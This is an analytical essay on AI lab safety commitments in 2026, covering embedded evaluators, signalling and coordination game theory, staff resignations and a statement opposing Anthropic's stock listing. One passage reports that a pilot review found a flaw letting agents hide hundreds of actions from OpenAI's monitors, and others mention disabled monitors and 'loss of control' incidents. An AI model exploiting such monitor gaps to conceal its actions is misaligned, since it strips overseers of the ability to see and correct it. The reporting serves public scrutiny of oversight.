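The rules on conversations limit what Apollo can publish. If an engineer tells someone from Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitor for a weekend, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo could still use the engineer's warning to guide its search, but the public might never hear of it.

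OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme breaks Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments to the White House and did not mention the pledge.

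Outside reviewers can be useful even with limited access. METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI for a pilot review of its AI monitoring system that began in July. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

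Evaluators do not themselves slow AI development. According to NDTV, AI companies present them as a way to advance safely without slowing down. Of the three steps in Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic took only one alone, and that step does not change its pace. Evaluators could later help with pacing by checking whether a lab that had agreed to stop a training run had done so, but none of the announced assignments at OpenAI includes that job.

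### The US government's answer

President Trump mostly rejected the signers' request to Washington. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Days later he promised never to "stifle" AI. The statement had asked the government only to develop the tools to slow AI down, which it could in theory do without ever using them. But officials are unlikely to put much effort into building tools the president has promised not to use.

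No court can enforce the White House accord of 29 September, but it has had some effect, since both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their evaluators. Altman had promised evaluators 17 days before anyone signed the accord, so ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* goes too far in reading OpenAI's reference to it as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act.

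Talks with China come closest to the international effort that the signers wanted. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments could use such talks to work out how to verify a slowdown by the other. Neither has said publicly that it intends to do so or credited the employees' statement.

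California has taken a harder line. In November, it sued OpenAI over what Attorney General Rob Bonta called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. He blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A year earlier, the attorney general's office had used its legal powers to win concessions on OpenAI's restructuring.

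## Why signing costs little, and when cheap statements still matter

In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, asked people why they had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. They sent 143 emails, mostly to early signatories, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

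They had other reasons for signing. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders declared AI too important to leave to the free market. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected the famous signatories to have an impact. Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics and AI laboratory in South Africa, said nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up".

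The study's 37 contributors amount to about 0.1% of the names now on FLI's page, and only about a quarter of the people emailed replied. Struckman and Kupiec concentrated on the earliest signatories, whom FLI had approached personally, and on people at MIT. Signatories with reservations may also have been more eager to explain themselves. The paper was coursework and was not peer reviewed. We can't use it to estimate what share of all signatories expected a pause, but it does show that some respected experts signed a demand they thought unrealistic or wrong, which people rarely do when signing could seriously harm them.

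### Costly signals and cheap talk

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an action can reveal something about the person who takes it. Employers can't see how able a job applicant is. But if studying is harder for less able people, a degree may be worth the effort only for the able ones. Employers can then use degrees to identify able applicants, even if students learn nothing useful. They couldn't do this with something that both groups found equally easy.

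An open letter usually fails this test. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a lab is committed to safety, meaning that it would put safety before speed. Signing a letter brings the lab goodwill worth 5 and awkward questions from investors, which count as a loss of 1. The lab gains 4 by signing whether or not it is committed, so both kinds of lab sign, and outsiders who see the signature should still think the chance is 30%.

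Now suppose the lab can instead accept a three-month delay to its next model, enforced by auditors. The delay costs any lab 9 in lost business, but a committed lab values the extra testing time at 5, so its net cost is 4. If the goodwill is still worth 5, a committed lab gains 1 by accepting and an uncommitted lab loses 4. Only a committed lab accepts, so outsiders can tell from a lab's choice whether it is committed.

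The delay separates the two labs only when the goodwill it earns is worth between 4 and 9. If the goodwill were worth 3, neither lab would accept the delay. If it were worth 10, perhaps because a large government contract would go to whichever lab looked safest, both would. Large rewards for caution can therefore make a lab's motives harder to judge, although the public would still get the delay, which may be worth more than knowing the motives.

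A signer gives up even less when the letter's demand would help them. The pause proposed in 2023, for example, would have helped Elon Musk, who was setting up xAI at the time.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and it binds nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still carry some information if the speaker and the listener want similar things. Suppose a lab privately knows how dangerous its next model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and every score is equally likely. A regulator wants one day of delay per point, and the lab wants 10 days fewer.

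If the regulator believed exact scores, the lab would report 10 points too few. But it can honestly say "low" for scores below 70 and "high" for scores above. The regulator responds with the middle of each range, 35 days for "low" and 85 for "high". A lab with a score of exactly 70 wants 60 days, which is equally far from 35 and 85. A lab with a lower score prefers 35 days and one with a higher score prefers 85, so neither has a reason to lie. If the regulator and the lab disagree by 25 days or more, no message is believable, so the regulator imposes 50 days whatever the lab says.

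A vague statement is therefore not always evasive, because a sceptical listener might not believe a more precise one. By the same reasoning, a professor's warning about AI carries more weight than an executive's if the professor's interests are closer to the public's.

### Four ways to make a promise expensive

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They use four kinds of costly signal from research on international relations, which also work as a way to sort what the labs have promised:

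| Kind of signal | When the lab pays | Example | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell short | The lab can rewrite the pledge |
| Sunk cost | At once, with no way to recover it | The training pauses of summer 2026 | The lab may have had to stop anyway |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly | OpenAI's monitoring, which needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers | The lab can quietly stop paying |
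| Reducible cost | At once, but it may earn the money back | Strict filters against biological misuse, which probably put off some legitimate customers | An uncommitted lab might also see a profit in it |

Anthropic's pledge to pause was the clearest attempt by a lab to bind itself, but nobody outside the company could penalise it for dropping the pledge in February 2026. Dropping it did some damage to Anthropic's reputation, yet investors were eager to buy its shares nine months later.

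Anthropic has made a more binding commitment through the way its directors are chosen. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that an independent group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of the board even now that the company has public shareholders. This is presumably harder to undo than a policy that management can rewrite. The directors would have the authority to stop a training run, though the arrangement doesn't guarantee that they ever would.

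In 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, to be provided over four years, which would have made the promise an instalment cost. The team's members found out that the computing power wasn't arriving long before the public did. Signals of this kind need someone to check that the instalments arrive, and embedded evaluators might be able to do that.

In a paper, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner credit Anthropic with giving up revenue by holding back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released something comparable. They contrast this with the corner-cutting they thought ChatGPT's release had encouraged. Sam Altman reportedly complained about the paper to Toner, who was then a director of OpenAI, and weeks later she was one of the directors who removed him.

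It is often hard to know whether an uncommitted lab would have made the same sacrifices. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a dispute in which Dario Amodei listed decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, clashing with the US military, and contributing 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the decision. If so, a less committed lab might have done the same in those cases.

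Nathan Calvin, the critic whom Amodei was answering, had his own list, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the abandoned pledge to pause. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can spend money to make its models safer and much more to build them sooner. Looking only at Amodei's list would be like judging a lab's commitment by the audited delay it accepted, without noticing that it had also doubled its next training run.

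### When cheap talk helps labs to coordinate

The organisers of an open letter can reply that some people would act if others did, and that they want those people to find out about each other, not to prove anyone's sincerity. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had this kind of common knowledge in mind in May 2023, and a simple game shows how it could change what labs do.

Two labs each decide whether to pause or race, without seeing the other's choice:

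| | Lab B pauses | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A pauses** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

Both labs would rather pause together than race together. But if A thinks B is only 50% likely to pause, pausing is worth 2 to A on average and racing is worth 2.5, so A races. If B has the same doubts about A, it races too, and each lab gets 2 instead of the 4 it could have had.

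More generally, if A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than two-thirds. If a joint public statement raised *p* from 50% to 80%, pausing would be worth 3.2 to A and racing 2.8. The statement would lead A to pause, and B too if it had become equally confident, without changing any of the payoffs.

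This works only if the statement is public. If A only read a private letter from B, A might worry that B had doubts about A's reply and would race to protect itself. When both publicly sign the same text, each knows what the other has seen.

The condition gets harder to meet as more labs join. Suppose there are five labs, and a pause is worthwhile only if all of them pause. Each lab then needs to believe there is more than a two-thirds chance that the other four will all pause. If the labs decide independently, each of those four has to be about 90% likely to pause, so a single lab that the others don't expect to pause could be enough to keep everyone racing.

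The payoffs in the game matter even more. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by pausing. Even a lab that was certain its rival would pause should race, so no statement of intentions can help. A government could change this by fining any lab that raced. A fine of 3 would reduce the payoff for racing alone to 2 and the payoff for racing together to −1, making pausing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

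Executives often talk as if they were in the first game. Google's Sundar Pichai asked what a pause would mean if others were not pausing, which suggests he might have paused if they had. But an executive in the second game would say the same, because complaining about rivals sounds better than admitting that you prefer a lead to a shared pause.

Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator gives some support to the second game. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presented this as a potential competitive advantage. If a lead does grow in this way, racing alone could be very valuable. But an executive who thought that the winner would probably lose control of its AI should value racing alone at much less than 4. A statement that convinced executives of this danger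 would change the payoffs themselves, which could matter more than anything they learned from it about their rivals.

### Would a lab that meant to race promise the same?

*Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), by the game theorist Robert Aumann, raises an objection that applies even to the first game. A lab that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to pause. It would therefore promise to pause, as would a lab that intended to keep the promise. The rival learns nothing from the promise and should keep its estimate at 50%.

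Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin answered part of this in *Cheap Talk* (1996). They agreed that a speaker may want a promise believed even when it is false. But if the other side believes the promise and pauses, the speaker does best by keeping it, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. In the first game, a lab that broke such a promise would do so because it feared that its rival did not trust it. In the second game, it would break the promise even if its rival trusted it, because doing so is more profitable.

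Experiments suggest that people trust such promises more than Aumann's argument implies they should. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Russell Cooper and colleagues had volunteers play games in which one choice was safe and another paid more if both players made it. Players almost always reached the better result when both could first announce their plans, but did so less reliably when only one could. The volunteers were playing for small sums, and an AI company with billions of dollars at stake would probably be more suspicious. Still, the result suggests that matching public promises would work better than a promise by one company.

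None of the three best-known mass statements contained such promises. Lab heads who signed the sentence on extinction could have come away believing that their rivals were worried, but with no better idea of whether those rivals would stop. Reliable checks would help more, because a lab that could see a rival's training runs would not have to take the rival's word.

### Names that staff kept off a letter

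A retired professor risks very little by signing a letter criticising OpenAI, but an employee may risk a job and a great deal of money. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which called for whistle-blower protections. Seven gave their names and six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of a frontier lab to sign by name.

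The missing names support the signers' main complaint, even though anonymous signatures normally deserve less weight because readers cannot check who the people are or what they know. The signers were asking companies not to punish staff who spoke about risks, and those with the most to fear from OpenAI were unwilling to reveal their names.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed by name, had already left OpenAI. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep such shares. Even if he lost nothing in the end, his refusal was a costly signal because he expected to lose the shares when he made it.

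By July 2026, when OpenAI's executives supported *Pacing the Frontier*, their staff had much less to lose by signing, so outsiders could learn less about a signer from the signature.

Signing a letter can also have a great effect even when the signers risk little. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave when they had jobs available at Microsoft.

### What Jacob Coxon gave up

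In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives", according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He wanted the companies to coordinate and suggested they might need to stop improving their models for a time. X counted more than 125 million views of the post.

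Coxon left Anthropic after only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested, or became theirs to keep. He therefore left without any. The value of what he gave up is not public, but The Week's *Anthropic* reports that nearly all of the company's 5,300 employees were millionaires after it listed on the stock market in November. His first shares would have vested around then.

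Critics have often dismissed warnings of extinction as marketing. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence against that explanation in his own case. As he pointed out, someone who exaggerated AI's power in order to profit from Anthropic's shares would have waited another two months to resign. The resignation is weaker evidence about other motives. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might benefit from a rival's embarrassment, although he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly. Coxon had pledged to donate his equity by the day of Anthropic's listing, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that he hoped to profit from OpenAI's shares.

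The sacrifice shows that he was sincere, but he could still be mistaken. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he also thought Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible lab. A company with that belief would value winning highly and have little faith in its rivals' promises, so it would be hard to persuade to pause.

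Some people still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Replying was probably a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but it was more informative than most signatures because Hubinger was criticising his own employer on the subject he was responsible for.

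Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, credits Coxon with starting a "preference cascade". This happens when people have kept their views to themselves because they think few others share them. When one person speaks, a few more feel safe doing the same, and they encourage others in turn. A public act can spread common knowledge in this way too. Those who speak next may risk much less than the first person did.

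David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, was among those who resigned later. He admitted that by then such a warning had become "something of a cliché". He may have given up as much as Coxon did by resigning, or more, but the public had become used to such resignations.

Neither company adopted the pause that Coxon suggested. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that both saw his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work, at a time when they needed to raise money before going public. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" within a week of the resignation, but Anthropic had already promised in August to explain its plans for pacing, so the attention to Coxon probably did no more than speed up the essay.

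### The statement against Anthropic's listing

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of outsiders published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. *The MisAnthropic Statement* also said the company had quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that served its own interests.

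The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, called the signers a "rare coalition" in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The site soon listed about 90 signers, including the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed.

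None of the people listed gave Anthropic as their employer. Most were professors, writers or campaigners who needed nothing from the company, so they risked little by signing. A few, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company, might have gained from damage to Anthropic.

Verdon's signature is more surprising than the PauseAI founder's, because an advocate of speed seems to have little reason to attack a company for racing. But the statement combined several complaints, and he may have signed because of the lobbying. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks of CAIS as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". As with Vardi and the pause letter, we can't assume that everyone who signed accepted every charge.

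The charges also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anthropic's revised safety policy is public, and so is the filing in which it told investors about Claude's role in building new versions of Claude. The charge of self-serving lobbying is harder to settle. According to Mint, CAIS alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York. Amodei points to his company's support for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The signers offered no technical test of Anthropic's models, so readers had to judge the company's safety from its conduct.

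Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who signed, urged investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones". The National reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The listing went ahead on schedule. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite index fell by more than 2% that day and that US indexes were at seven-month lows. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company had set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors, the people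 most likely to hear Tegmark's appeal in the news.

The price might have been slightly higher without the statement, but any effect was too small to see. The timing helped the signers get publicity but gave them little chance of changing the sale, since large investors usually place their orders before the last day. The signers could refuse to buy shares, but there were plenty of other buyers. Unlike the critics of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, they also had not addressed anyone who could stop the listing.

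A share price is also a poor measure of whether investors believed the charges, because it reflects how much money they expect Anthropic to make. An investor who believed the company was racing to build self-improving AI first might have bought more shares for that reason.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise could constrain the company a little, because journalists and evaluators can quote it back to him. But a chief executive with no intention of slowing down could have made the same promise, since Amodei gave no threshold at which Anthropic would stop and named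 nobody who would decide whether it had kept its word.

The listing could make the promise either easier or harder to keep. Amodei argued that a stronger financial position would strengthen the company's resolve, and with about $79 billion in new money, Anthropic can afford a delay of a few months. But its new public shareholders bought in at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion and expect fast growth. In the earlier example, the committed lab lost 4 and gained 5 from an audited delay. If shareholder pressure raised the loss to 6, even the committed lab would refuse the delay.
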